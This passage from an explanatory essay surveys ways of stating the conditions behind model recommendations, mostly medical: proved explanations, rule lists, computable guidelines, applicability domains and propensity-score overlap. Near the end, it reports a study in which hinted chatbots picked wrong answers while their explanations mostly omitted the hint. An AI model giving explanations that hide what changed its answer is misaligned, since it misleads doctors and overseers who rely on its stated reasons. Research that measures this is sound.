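The difference can be large. For one person in a set of income data, the model was 98% confident, but the ordinary explanation, with five features, guaranteed only 51%. An explanation with six features guaranteed 89%. It wasn't the old one with a feature added, since it dropped two features and brought in three others, so the program has to start the search afresh. These are the averages for "yes" outputs when the stronger explanations had to guarantee at least 75% of the explained case's score:

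| Data | Model's confidence | Ordinary guarantee | Features | Stronger guarantee | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Income | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushrooms | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spam | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

Chagas and colleagues found a stronger guarantee without using more features in 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the output. The ordinary guarantees in the table are not far above 50%, so a doctor who reads "admit, 92%" next to an ordinary explanation shouldn't assume that the 92% holds throughout the region. Even the stronger guarantee is about the model's own score and doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a model can be confident and wrong.

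### Explaining a refusal to decide

Some models give no answer when their score is close to the cut-off, and pass the case to a person. This is different from giving no answer because a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. The person who takes over may want to know why the model gave no answer.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) gives a method for explaining these refusals in linear models. Suppose a lender's model gives up to 50 points for income, 30 for savings and 20 for time in a job. It approves applicants with 50 points or more, rejects those with 40 or fewer, and refuses to decide the rest, who go to a loan officer. For an applicant with the full 50 points for income, income alone guarantees approval, because the other features can't take points away. Another applicant has 25 points for income, 10 for savings and 10 for time in a job, for a total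 of 45. If time in the job could vary, the total could be anything from 35 to 55, so the applicant might be rejected or approved. The same is true if income or savings could vary, so the refusal depends on all three features.

For an approval, the program only has to keep the lowest possible score above one limit. It calculates how much fixing each feature's value would raise that score, then adds features to the explanation, largest gain first, until the score reaches the limit. This gives the explanation with the fewest features. For a refusal, the program has to keep both the highest and lowest possible scores inside the band, and a feature that helps with one limit may help little with the other. Fernandes and Rocha therefore use a 0–1 integer program, in which a solver decides whether to include each feature and keeps the number included as small as possible.

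The tests covered ten datasets. On the heart disease data, the model refused to classify 42% of patients and was right about 96% of the others, compared with 86% when it had to classify everyone. Explaining a refusal took less than 6 milliseconds on the nine datasets with up to 60 features, and 167 milliseconds on images of handwritten digits. Explanations of refusals were longer than explanations of decisions on seven of the ten datasets. On the diabetes data, which had the narrowest refusal band, they included all eight features, although the model refused to classify only three patients. For digits that could be a 3 or an 8, they included 533 of the 784 pixels on average.

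The refusal explanations for heart disease averaged 6.84 features, while an older method that doesn't try to find the fewest features averaged 6.61. A lower average for the older method should be impossible if both methods explained the same patients correctly, so one figure looks wrong.

A loan officer learns very little from a list of every feature on the form. But that list may be the correct explanation for an applicant near the middle of a narrow band, since almost any change would have led to a decision.

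### What a proof costs

Checking whether a set of features guarantees an output is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every model. In practice, the time it takes depends on the kind of model. For linear models, Fernandes and Rocha needed about 1 to 3 milliseconds to explain a decision on the nine smaller datasets and 23 milliseconds on the digits. The anchors method, which uses sampling, took more than four minutes on the digits, so a proof can be faster than sampling. Single decision trees are also easy, but random forests and boosted trees take more work. The developers turn each path through a tree into a statement such as "if age is 30 or over and income is under 50,000, this tree outputs 1", and the solver has to consider how the paths of all the trees combine.

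Neural networks are the hardest models to prove conditions for. In a common design, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each neuron to represent whether it is on (a positive total) or off. The largest networks that Rocha Filho and colleagues explained had 34 neurons between input and output, which allows 2^34, or about 17 billion, combinations of on and off. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them, but the number doubles with every added neuron, and a network that reads chest X-rays has far more than 34. Fernandes and Rocha describe exact methods as impractical for medium and large models, especially deep neural networks with many inputs.

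Researchers have suggested approximating a large network near one case with a linear model that gives no answer wherever it can't imitate the network well, but they haven't tried this yet. The proof would apply to the linear model, and sampling would still be needed to test whether the network itself behaves the same way.

### Long explanations and a few exceptions

Even when a proof takes little computation, the explanation may be too long to use. Explanations of the random forests' decisions needed an average of 5.5 of 13 features on a heart disease dataset, but 35.9 of 60 on a sonar dataset. Fernandes and Rocha's method finds the shortest explanation that exists, but still needed 28 of 57 features to explain a linear model's decisions about spam.

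Anchors for the same decisions about spam had 1.24 conditions on average. They are short because they allow exceptions, sometimes too many. On a set of credit-card records in which nearly every case gets the same output, anchors averaged 0.19 conditions, so most had none, while the proved explanations averaged 15.8 of 29 features. An anchor with no conditions applies to every record and passes the 95% threshold there, but it doesn't explain any particular case.

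A compromise is to keep the exact calculation but allow some exceptions. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, look for a set of features such that fixing their values keeps the output the same with a probability above a chosen level δ when the other features vary. This probability is the same as an anchor's precision, but the program calculates it from the model's structure instead of estimating it from samples. For a decision tree, it can add up the shares of cases that follow each path.

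Allowing exceptions makes the search harder because freeing a feature can turn a set of fixed features that fails into one that passes, which can't happen with a full guarantee. Among the 16 equally likely types of patient, fixing "65 or over" and "urea 7 or below" gives "admit" with a probability of 0.5, but fixing only "65 or over" gives 0.625. If δ is 0.6, the longer set fails and the shorter one passes. A program that stops at the first failure can therefore miss a shorter explanation, and checking every subset takes too long when there are many features.

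For models in general, Izza and colleagues expect that solvers will remain unable to find the smallest such sets. They instead look for sets from which no single feature can be removed without the set ceasing to qualify. For decision trees, a program can find these in time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. In their experiments, the sets usually also met the stricter condition that no smaller set within them qualified.

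Accepting a threshold of 95% seems reasonable if it gives a condition that a doctor can remember. But as with anchors, the probability depends on how the other features vary, and the exceptions may all belong to one group.

### The model's output and the patient's good

These proofs establish the same-output claim but not the data-support, accuracy or benefit claims, because they depend only on the model and not on medical facts. The patient with chronic lung disease, for whom 89% is normal, gets the same explanation and guarantee as the first patient. A model that sent home everyone who needed a bed would have equally valid abductive explanations.

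Proved reasons can still help people judge a model, because people can compare them with medical ones. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, tried to make this comparison systematic. They call a symptom, or a combination of symptoms, *critical* if it alone is enough for clinicians to make a positive diagnosis. When a patient has critical symptoms, their strict standard requires the model to make the positive diagnosis and all its abductive explanations to include those symptoms. To test this, a program lets the critical features take any value and checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the output. If they do, some abductive explanation leaves out the critical symptoms, and the patient counts as a case of misalignment.

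The researchers trained three simple models on each of three datasets: 569 breast tumours, 303 heart patients and 1,242 answers to a survey about mental health in the technology industry.

| Data | Cases with the critical combination | Share in which the model met the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 180 | About 14% for the best model |
| Heart disease | 37 | About 86% for the worst model, over 94% for the best |
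| Mental health | 16 | Not tested because there were too few cases |

All the models in the first two rows diagnosed every critical case as positive, so testing accuracy on these cases would have shown no difference between the datasets.

No clinician supplied the critical symptoms, which makes the results weaker than they look. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations that never occurred with a negative diagnosis, and with only 37 patients such a combination could easily be a coincidence. The combination for breast cancer is also medically odd because it includes a low score for dents in the outline of the cell nuclei, which would normally point to a benign tumour, so the labels may be the wrong way round. The study shows how to compare models with clinical reasoning, but not how closely these models match it.

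The strict standard also wrongly counts a second good reason against a model. Suppose doctors regarded "65 or over and under 92%" as critical. The invented model contains that rule, but it would fail the standard for the patient who passes all four of the model's tests, because high urea and confusion are also enough for admission. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser standard, which requires only one explanation to contain the critical symptoms.

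The explanations for the mental health data are informative even without the test. The models predicted whether people had sought treatment. Being a US citizen was a relevant feature in 158 of the 553 positive cases for one model and in 165 for another. Clinicians would not accept citizenship as a symptom, although it may well predict who seeks treatment.

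## Systems that decide by explicit conditions

If software makes a recommendation by checking an explicit condition, developers don't need sampling or a solver to find that condition. The claim that every case meeting the condition gets the same recommendation is then true by construction, as long as the doctor sees the whole condition.

### Computable guidelines

Programmers have written the conditions for medical recommendations by hand since the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which suggested antibiotics for serious infections. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that uses if-then rules from human experts. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) counts expert systems among the first successful kinds of AI. Formats such as Arden Syntax and PROforma later gave hospitals standard ways to write rules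 that a computer could run on patient records. A guideline written this way is called a *computable guideline*.

Chen, Salazar and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning*, describe a program that covers the American heart failure guideline of 2013, which has more than 60 complex rules. One of these warns doctors not to give beta blockers, which slow the heart, to patients who are retaining fluid or recently did so, unless they also give diuretics, which remove fluid. The program's rule for beta blockers has four parts:

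| Part | What the program checks or does |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | The patient has heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction (the heart pumps out too little of its blood at each beat), and has or has had symptoms |
| Exclusion | The program finds no reason to reject beta blockers for this patient |
| Exception | If the patient retains fluid or recently did, the program must also be able to recommend diuretics |
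| Action | Recommend beta blockers, in the guideline's strongest class |

*MedGuideX (2026)* automatically converts recommendations in clinical guidelines into short computer programs. A language model first extracts each recommendation's target population, clinical condition, action, exceptions and grade of evidence. The procedure discards recommendations that it can't express as a condition and an action, so the computable guideline may lack some of the original's advice.

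The heart failure program needs a recorded fact to establish eligibility, but for exclusions it uses *negation as failure*, treating a statement as false if it can't prove it true. If nobody has recorded a patient's asthma, a common reason to avoid beta blockers, the program finds no reason to reject the drug and recommends it. *A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management* (Chen, Marple and colleagues, 2016) presents the ability to work with incomplete information as a strength, and a program that refused to advise until somebody had ruled out every contraindication would be of little use. But an accurate explanation would state the condition as "no contraindication on record", which is weaker than "no contraindication".

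The program can also start from a treatment the doctor enters and look for facts that would make the guideline recommend it. This is an unusual use of stated conditions, because the program supplies them for the doctor's recommendation instead of its own. In a test on ten patients, three of the doctors' treatments already followed the guideline. For four others, the program listed symptoms or conditions that the doctor might have overlooked. For the remaining three, it found nothing that would justify the treatment, which suggests that the doctor should reconsider. Ten patients are too few to show how often this would help.

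### A reasoner over a knowledge graph

Some newer systems store medical knowledge as a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts such as which findings are typical of which disease. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an explanation engine built on an existing program that compares patients with graphs for dengue, malaria and influenza. The engine applies written rules to that program's results and recommends actions. For each patient and disease, it records the rules it used in a separate *trace*.

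The engine tracks separately whether a finding has been measured, how completely the data describe it, and how well it matches the disease. It recommends a test only if the finding is critical for the disease and unmeasured, and a list of permitted actions includes a test for it. In an experiment on 30 patients with three traces each, Das and colleagues removed this distinction by making the engine treat incomplete or non-matching findings as missing. The recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, the engine no longer counted haemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that can be a warning sign, because the data on it were incomplete. It then recommended oral fluids and rest instead of urgent review.

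The main audit covered 11,289 patients and 33,867 traces. Of these, 6,720 patients and 20,160 traces came from the dengue and malaria datasets, and the rest came from an influenza dataset.

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The trace contains some facts | 33,867 of 33,867 |
| The trace contains a report | 33,867 of 33,867 |
| Scores match those of the underlying program | 203,202 of 203,202 |
| Each item of knowledge leads to a source file | 1,715,928 of 1,715,928 |
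| Labels for measured and missing findings agree | 1,703,811 of 1,715,928 (99.29%) |

These checks are less demanding than they appear from the numbers. A trace passes the first two if the relevant cells aren't empty. Das and colleagues also planted 450 faults, such as invented rule names, and a checking program caught all of them. They say the results show only that people can audit the system, writing that "traceability enables rule inspection, not clinical validation." The two clinicians on the team reviewed the policy for recommending actions, but nobody tested whether following it helps patients.

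Even the same-output claim holds only partly here. The rules determine the recommended actions, but the diagnosis comes from the underlying program, which uses a statistical method to divide patients into two groups by similarity. No fixed cut-off separates the groups, so a doctor can't identify a condition for the diagnosis. The traces are also incomplete, because the step that records supporting evidence keeps at most eight findings and leaves out the numerical test they had to pass.

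### Rule lists and the meaning of "else if"

Algorithms can also learn explicit conditions from data. A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order, stopping at the first one that fits. Letham and colleagues give a short example, which estimates the chance that a passenger on the *Titanic* survived:

- If the passenger was a man: 21%.
- Else if in third class: 44%.
- Else if in first class: 96%.
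- Else: 88%.

The line "in first class: 96%" seems to cover everyone in first class, but the program reaches it only for passengers who fit neither of the earlier lines. It therefore applies to women and children in first class, while men in first class get 21%. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the conditions as printed, the full condition for line j is

aⱼ AND NOT a₁ AND NOT a₂ … AND NOT aⱼ₋₁

The hidden conditions matter only when an earlier line gives a different output. As a rule list, the invented admission model would be "if 65 or over and saturation under 92%, admit; else if urea above 7 and confused, admit; else don't admit". Swapping the two "admit" lines would not change the output. But the final "else" means "(under 65 or saturation of at least 92%) and (urea of 7 or below or not confused)", which a doctor would struggle to work out at a bedside.

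The same problem affects the main model of Letham and colleagues, which estimates the risk of a stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They used the records of 12,586 patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. This is one of the lists their algorithm produced:

| Condition, in order | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% |
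| Else if cerebrovascular disorder (usually an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Else if an earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
| Else if a blocked or narrowed neck artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Else if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Else if 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Else | 8.7% |

If a screen showed only "applies to patients aged 70 or under: risk 4.6%", a doctor might use it for a 65-year-old who had already had a stroke. The model's estimate for that patient is 47.8%. Software that shows one line of a rule list should therefore also show the earlier conditions that must be false for that line to apply.

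To build such a list, the program first collects about 2,200 candidate conditions, each consisting of one or two facts that are true of at least 10% of the patients. It then repeatedly moves, adds or removes a line, favouring lists that are short and fit the data well. The risk on each line is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of patients who reach that line and s is how many of them had a stroke. If 98 patients reached a line and 23 had strokes, the estimate would be 24/100, or 24%.

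Each line of the list comes with an accuracy claim and a measure of how much data supports it. For patients with an earlier mini-stroke, the list gives a 95% range of 19.5% to 28.4%, which would be wider if fewer patients had reached that line. However, the program chose the conditions using the same patients it used to calculate the percentages, so the percentages may be somewhat off for new patients. When Letham and colleagues repeated the procedure on five overlapping sets of patients, the lists shared many conditions but were not identical, so the conditions a doctor sees depend partly on which patients the developers included.

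### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, who worked on the stroke model, has made the best-known argument for using such models in medicine and criminal justice. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that if an explanation matched a black box everywhere, the explanation could replace it. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Since readable models are often just as accurate, Rudin sees no good reason to use anything else when the stakes are high.

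The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for an explanation that imitates the whole model, but not for a condition that a solver has proved for one region of inputs. Such proofs are practical mainly for fairly small models, which a readable model could often replace.

Most of the argument therefore depends on accuracy. Letham and colleagues compared their lists with other methods on patients that the methods had not learned from. The percentages show how often each method gave a higher risk to a patient who had a stroke than to one who didn't, so guessing would score 50%:

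| Method | Correct order | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many rule lists | 77.5% | No |
| Random forest | 77.4% | No |
| One rule list | 75.6% | Yes |
| CHADS₂, a points score that doctors use | 72.1% | Yes |
| CART, a standard decision tree | 70.4% | Yes |

The top two rows are a useful check on Rudin's claim. Averaging over many lists made the same method about 2 percentage points better but unreadable, so readability slightly reduced performance here. The single list still beat both the score doctors were already using and a decision tree from a standard algorithm, which chooses one split at a time and can't undo an early mistake. Readable models may sometimes be inaccurate only because somebody used a poor algorithm to build them.

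Rudin's own main example is the COMPAS risk score, a commercial product that American courts use. It has more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

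(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Short lists are also less likely to contain clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

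Readable models can be more accurate, according to Rudin, because developers can see what is wrong with them. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the models helped the team find faults in the data and significantly improve the predictions. Rudin concludes that organisations should not deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would only require them to report how accurate a readable model is. This seems hard to object to, since it would establish the accuracy for each application without assuming the answer.

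### Images, long lists and old rules

Rudin's claim about accuracy covers data whose features mean something to people. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images and that a readable model is much harder to define there. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a clinician can judge whether a patient's glucose is a sensible reason for a prediction, but a single pixel has no meaning. A condition such as "applies if pixel 4,012 is darker than 80" would be explicit but unusable. Free text has a similar problem, because something has to turn a doctor's notes into facts before a rule can check them.

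Explicit rules can also become too numerous to read. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) worked with a model that uses 301 rules to predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Several rules can apply to the same patient, and they think doctors may not fully understand them. They therefore score factors such as body mass index by how often each appears in the rules that apply. This shortens the explanation but hides the cut-offs from the doctor, which is the main weakness of importance scores.

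The medical publisher BMJ says that collections of hundreds of rules are hard to manage and usually consider one disease at a time, which doesn't suit patients who have several. BMJ has a commercial interest here, since it sells a knowledge graph as the alternative, but its criticism is plausible. Sensible rules for heart failure and kidney disease can recommend incompatible drugs. Rudin argues that the explanation of each decision can be short even when the model is large, because only part of the model applies to any one patient.

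Written rules also go out of date. A program that encodes the 2013 heart failure guideline will keep following it until somebody edits the code, though a developer can at least find the line to change. Switching to a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge (2026)* found that such models often failed to update old recommendations after a guideline had changed.

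### Conditions written by language models

A language model that gives medical advice can easily add a condition such as "unless the patient is pregnant". How developers use the model determines whether the condition affects the advice.

If a language model writes a condition as code and a separate program applies it, the condition is certain to govern the answer. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model (2026)*, a language model translates British guidelines into logical rules and a patient's description into facts. A logic solver then works out the recommendations, and users can trace each one to a rule. The model can still make mistakes when translating. *CPGPrompt (2026)* found that a language model was less precise with conditions about time, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks, and people had to check every decision tree.

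In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a language model reads the patient's record, fixed rules choose the path through the guideline, and the model writes up the result. They compared it with language models that follow the guideline themselves. On one test, the system reached the guideline's conclusion in 96% of cases, against 84% for the best alternative using the same model. On another, it led by less than half a percentage point.

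Fixed rules can't correct facts that the model has misread. On lung cancer records, Lu and colleagues' system got the exact stage of the cancer right in at most 32% of cases, although it still did better than the systems it was compared with. The tests used only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison may not hold for the much larger models that people now use.

*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions a more limited role. Its system stores medical facts with conditions, such as "lisinopril treats high blood pressure, except in patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys". When a question mentions such a patient, the system blocks that fact and passes others, such as one recommending the drug amlodipine instead, to a language model, which uses them to write the answer.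 On 100 questions whose answers depend on a condition, the system gave exactly the expected answer 82% of the time, compared with 57% when it used the same facts without blocking any.

So the conditions clearly influenced the answers, which is more than most work on language models has shown. But nothing forces the model that writes the final answer to follow them. The system also blocks a fact only if the question contradicts its condition. If the question doesn't mention that a patient is pregnant, the system won't block a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, much as the heart failure program misses a contraindication that nobody recorded. The questions may also not be entirely reliable. Three annotators with medical expertise checked 30 of them, and all three gave the same verdict on the expected answer in only two thirds of cases.

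The results are much worse when a language model both decides and explains. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They ran all 1,936 combinations, so they knew exactly where each model's prediction changed. Then they asked the models for the smallest change to a patient that would reverse the prediction. The models got this right for only 10% to 19% of patients. When they were wrong, it was usually because the change they suggested was too small to reverse the prediction. When the question didn't ask for the smallest change, one model, o3, always named a change that worked, but on average it overshot the boundary by half the range of the data. Newer models may do better. The study tested counterfactuals rather than stated cut-offs, but a model that can't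 identify where its own output changes can't reliably state a cut-off such as "under 92%" either.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested the reasons that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave for their answers to 100 medical exam questions. For each question, they removed the information behind one step of the model's reasoning and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the stated reasons than it seems, because a question may contain several sufficient reasons for the same answer, as with the invented patient who passes all four of the admission model's tests.

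In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that a wrong answer was correct, and the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations and the other two models almost never did, so the explanations often left out what had changed the answer. A doctor who reads "unless the patient is pregnant" in a chatbot's advice therefore can't assume that the advice would have been different for a pregnant patient.

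## Limits set by the data behind a recommendation

A stated condition can describe a model perfectly and still cover patients the developers had no data on. For example, the invented model recommends admission for a 110-year-old with a saturation of 60%. To find out where data support a recommendation, developers have to study the records used to build the model as well as the model itself. Chemists have a standard method for this, and statisticians who compare treatments have a stricter one.

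### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use trained models to predict a compound's properties, such as whether it causes cancer, from numbers that describe its structure. *Use of Cell Viability Assay Data Improves the Prediction Accuracy* (2008) points out that such a model can give a prediction for any compound whose numbers a computer can calculate, even one very different from the compounds it was trained on. Developers therefore define an *applicability domain*, the range of inputs for which they consider the predictions reliable. An OECD guideline treats defining this domain as essential.

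The simplest domain is a range for each feature. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* (2025), a brain imaging paper, limits its models to collections of 10 to 150 experiments with at most 300 subjects in each. The developers knew the exact ranges in their training data, which is rarely possible with hospital records. Ranges are easy to read, but they can include combinations that never occurred in the training data. If the training patients were aged 18 to 95 and had oxygen saturations of 70% to 100%, a 20-year-old with 71% would fall within both ranges, even if every training patient with a saturation that low was over 60.

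Distances avoid this problem. *Deep Learning-driven research for drug discovery*, which concerns malaria drugs, compares a new compound with the most similar one in the training data. It treats the prediction as less trustworthy if the distance between them is greater than

D = ȳ + Zσ

where ȳ is the average distance between training compounds and their nearest neighbours, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and Z is a number the developers choose. If ȳ is 2, σ is 0.8 and Z is 0.5, the limit is 2.4.

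Developers can also look for the inputs on which their model does badly. Chou, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ensemble learning for predicting ex vivo human placental barrier permeability*, for a model that predicts how easily chemicals cross the placenta. They predicted the permeability of each of the 66 training chemicals with a model trained on the other 65, and fitted a decision tree to the sizes of the errors. They then turned the branches with the largest errors into exclusion rules, one at a time, until the results stopped improving. The two resulting rules each excluded one chemical: riboflavin (vitamin B2) and the HIV drug lopinavir. The correlation between predictions and measurements rose from 0.85 to 0.89.

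A rule based on one chemical is not very convincing. None of the 21 chemicals in the separate test met either rule, so the test couldn't show whether the boundary works. But Chou and colleagues are right to insist on setting the boundary using only the training data. They criticise an earlier model whose developers excluded chemicals partly because the prediction had turned out wrong. Nobody could apply that boundary to a new chemical without already knowing whether the prediction was right.

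### How much to leave out

Cai, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BERT-AmPEP60*, tried several boundaries on the same model. It predicts how much of an antimicrobial peptide, a short chain of amino acids that can kill bacteria, it takes to stop *E. coli* or *S. aureus* from growing. They used the formula above, but measured distances from the centre of the training data. The errors are mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better:

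| Z | *E. coli*: peptides inside | Error | *S. aureus*: peptides inside | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.224 | 30% | 0.318 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.245 | 77% | 0.289 |
| 1.5 | 92% | 0.264 | 93% | 0.305 |
| 2.0 | 94% | 0.274 | 97% | 0.307 |
| No boundary | 100% | 0.266 | 100% | 0.303 |

For *E. coli*, the tightest boundary gave the best predictions but left out more than half of the peptides. The gain was also small. A typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 3.3 at an error of 0.266, and about 3.0 at an error of 0.224. Cai and colleagues preferred Z = 1.0, which keeps twice as many peptides. They chose it after seeing the test results, so some of the improvement may be luck.

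For *S. aureus*, predictions were worst within the tightest boundary. Peptides near the centre of the data were apparently no easier to predict than the rest. The centre of a dataset can even contain no data. For example, if a hospital's data came from young children and people over 80, the average patient would be about 45, even though it had no patients of that age.

Other chemical models have had mixed results too. *ERβ-Score* (2026) predicts whether compounds act on an oestrogen receptor, and 316 of its 339 test compounds were inside the domain. The model ranked an active compound above an inactive one 87% of the time inside the domain, but only 41% of the time for the 23 compounds outside, which is no better than guessing. *Odor-Sight* (2026) predicts whether compounds have a smell, and its error rate was 9% inside the domain and 15% outside. But only 40 compounds were outside, and the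 model got six of them wrong. At the 9% rate it would have got about four wrong, so the difference could easily be chance.

### What carries over to patients

Suppose developers trained an admission model on people with an average age of 70 and an average saturation of 92%, with standard deviations of 10 years and 4 percentage points. The first invented patient, who is 72 with a saturation of 89%, is 0.2 standard deviations from the average age and 0.75 from the average saturation, for a distance of √(0.2² + 0.75²) = 0.78. If the training patients' own distances average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.65, then Z = 1 sets the limit at 1.9. The 110-year-old with a saturation of 60% has a distance of 8.9, far outside that limit.

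*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) trained a separate neural network on each hospital's intensive care records to reproduce a patient's data. A large reproduction error means that the patient differs from those the network learned from, so a patient with the same readings can be ordinary in one hospital and unusual in another.

However, similarity is less informative for patients than for compounds. The patient with chronic lung disease has the same distance as the first patient, 0.78, because their readings are the same and the disease isn't a feature. Chemists have a milder version of this problem because software can calculate a compound's features from its structure, while a hospital record depends on what somebody thought to ask and write down. Even so, Cai and colleagues note that acidity and salt concentration affect their measurements, but they had too little data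 on either to include them in the model.

Chemists can also skip a compound that falls outside the domain or test it in the laboratory, but a doctor has to do something for the patient. Most importantly, a chemical model usually predicts a fixed property, whereas a treatment recommendation depends on what would happen under each of several choices.

### Propensity scores and overlap

Suppose developers want to know whether admission helps people with pneumonia, and have the records of 1,000 patients whom doctors either admitted or treated at home:

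| Group | Patients | Admitted | Treated at home | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, saturation under 92% | 300 | 294 | 6 | 0.98 |
| 65 or over, saturation 92% or more | 250 | 150 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Under 65, saturation under 92% | 150 | 105 | 45 | 0.70 |
| Under 65, saturation 92% or more | 300 | 15 | 285 | 0.05 |

The invented model recommends admission for everyone in the top row. The developers have records for 300 of these patients, which is plenty for predicting how similar patients do in hospital. But only six stayed at home, and one more death among them would raise the death rate at home by 17 percentage points. The records can therefore back a data-support claim about outcomes in hospital, but hardly a benefit claim, which requires comparing those outcomes with outcomes at home.

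The last column is the *propensity score*, the probability that a patient with features x gets the treatment:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

T is 1 for patients who were admitted and 0 for the others. *Overlap*, also called *positivity*, means that 0 < e(x) < 1, so patients of every kind have some chance of either choice. A score very close to 0 or 1 is nearly as bad as a score of exactly 0 or 1. A common method of comparing treatments weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they got, so each of the six patients at home would count as 1/0.02 = 50 people. *Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) describes a popular rule of thumb that discards everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. That leaves the two middle rows, or 400 of the 1,000 patients.

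Matsouaka and Zhou point out that the rule shrinks the sample and that developers choose such limits somewhat arbitrarily. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) notes that discarding patients also changes the question, since the answer then concerns only the patients who remain. *Incremental Propensity Score Interventions* (2026) covers a different approach, asking what would happen if doctors became somewhat more likely to treat, instead of comparing treating everybody with treating nobody. That may suit a health service planning a policy, but it doesn't establish what a doctor should do for one patient.

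A gap in overlap can arise by chance or for a reason. If doctors consider both options reasonable for a group but only a few such patients are in the data, collecting more records will fill the gap. If doctors always avoid a drug in patients with a certain illness because it would harm them, more records from the same hospitals will show the same gap. Matsouaka and Zhou observe that in such cases clinicians usually have a clear indication of which treatment suits the patient. Doctors probably admitted 98% of the patients in the top row because those patients were obviously ill. Poor overlap therefore means that these records can't be used to test a recommendation, not that the recommendation is doubtful. Any confidence in it has to come from elsewhere.

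### How OverRule describes the overlap

A doctor can't see whether a patient's propensity score is between 0.1 and 0.9. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, wanted observational studies to come with something like the entry criteria of a clinical trial. Their algorithm, OverRule, describes the region in which a comparison is possible:

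1. Find the populated region. This is the smallest region that contains at least a share α of the patients, such as 98%. The program mixes the real patients with made-up ones whose features are spread evenly over all possible values. It then looks for a rule that covers enough real patients and as few made-up ones as possible.
2. Find where each treatment is likely enough. The program trains a second model to predict which treatment a patient got, and marks the patients for whom every treatment has a probability above ε, usually 0.1.
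3. Describe the marked patients. The program looks for another rule that covers most of the marked patients and as few of the others as possible. A patient is in the overlap region if both rules apply.

In both searches, the program penalizes every clause and condition to keep the rules short. The rules are Boolean, meaning they combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For the 1,000 patients above, a perfect search would return "(65 or over and saturation 92% or more) or (under 65 and saturation under 92%)".

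The populated region matters because a propensity model, like any other, produces estimates even for people unlike anyone in its data. Oberst and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of two species of iris. An older method drew a single box around the overlap, and the box included several flowers of a third species that wasn't in the data.

The program can still miss gaps in the data. Oberst and colleagues tested this by deleting all men with an irregular heartbeat from a set of hospital records and checking whether the rules showed that this group was missing. The rules did so in 50% to 88% of runs, depending on α.

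### The rules in practice

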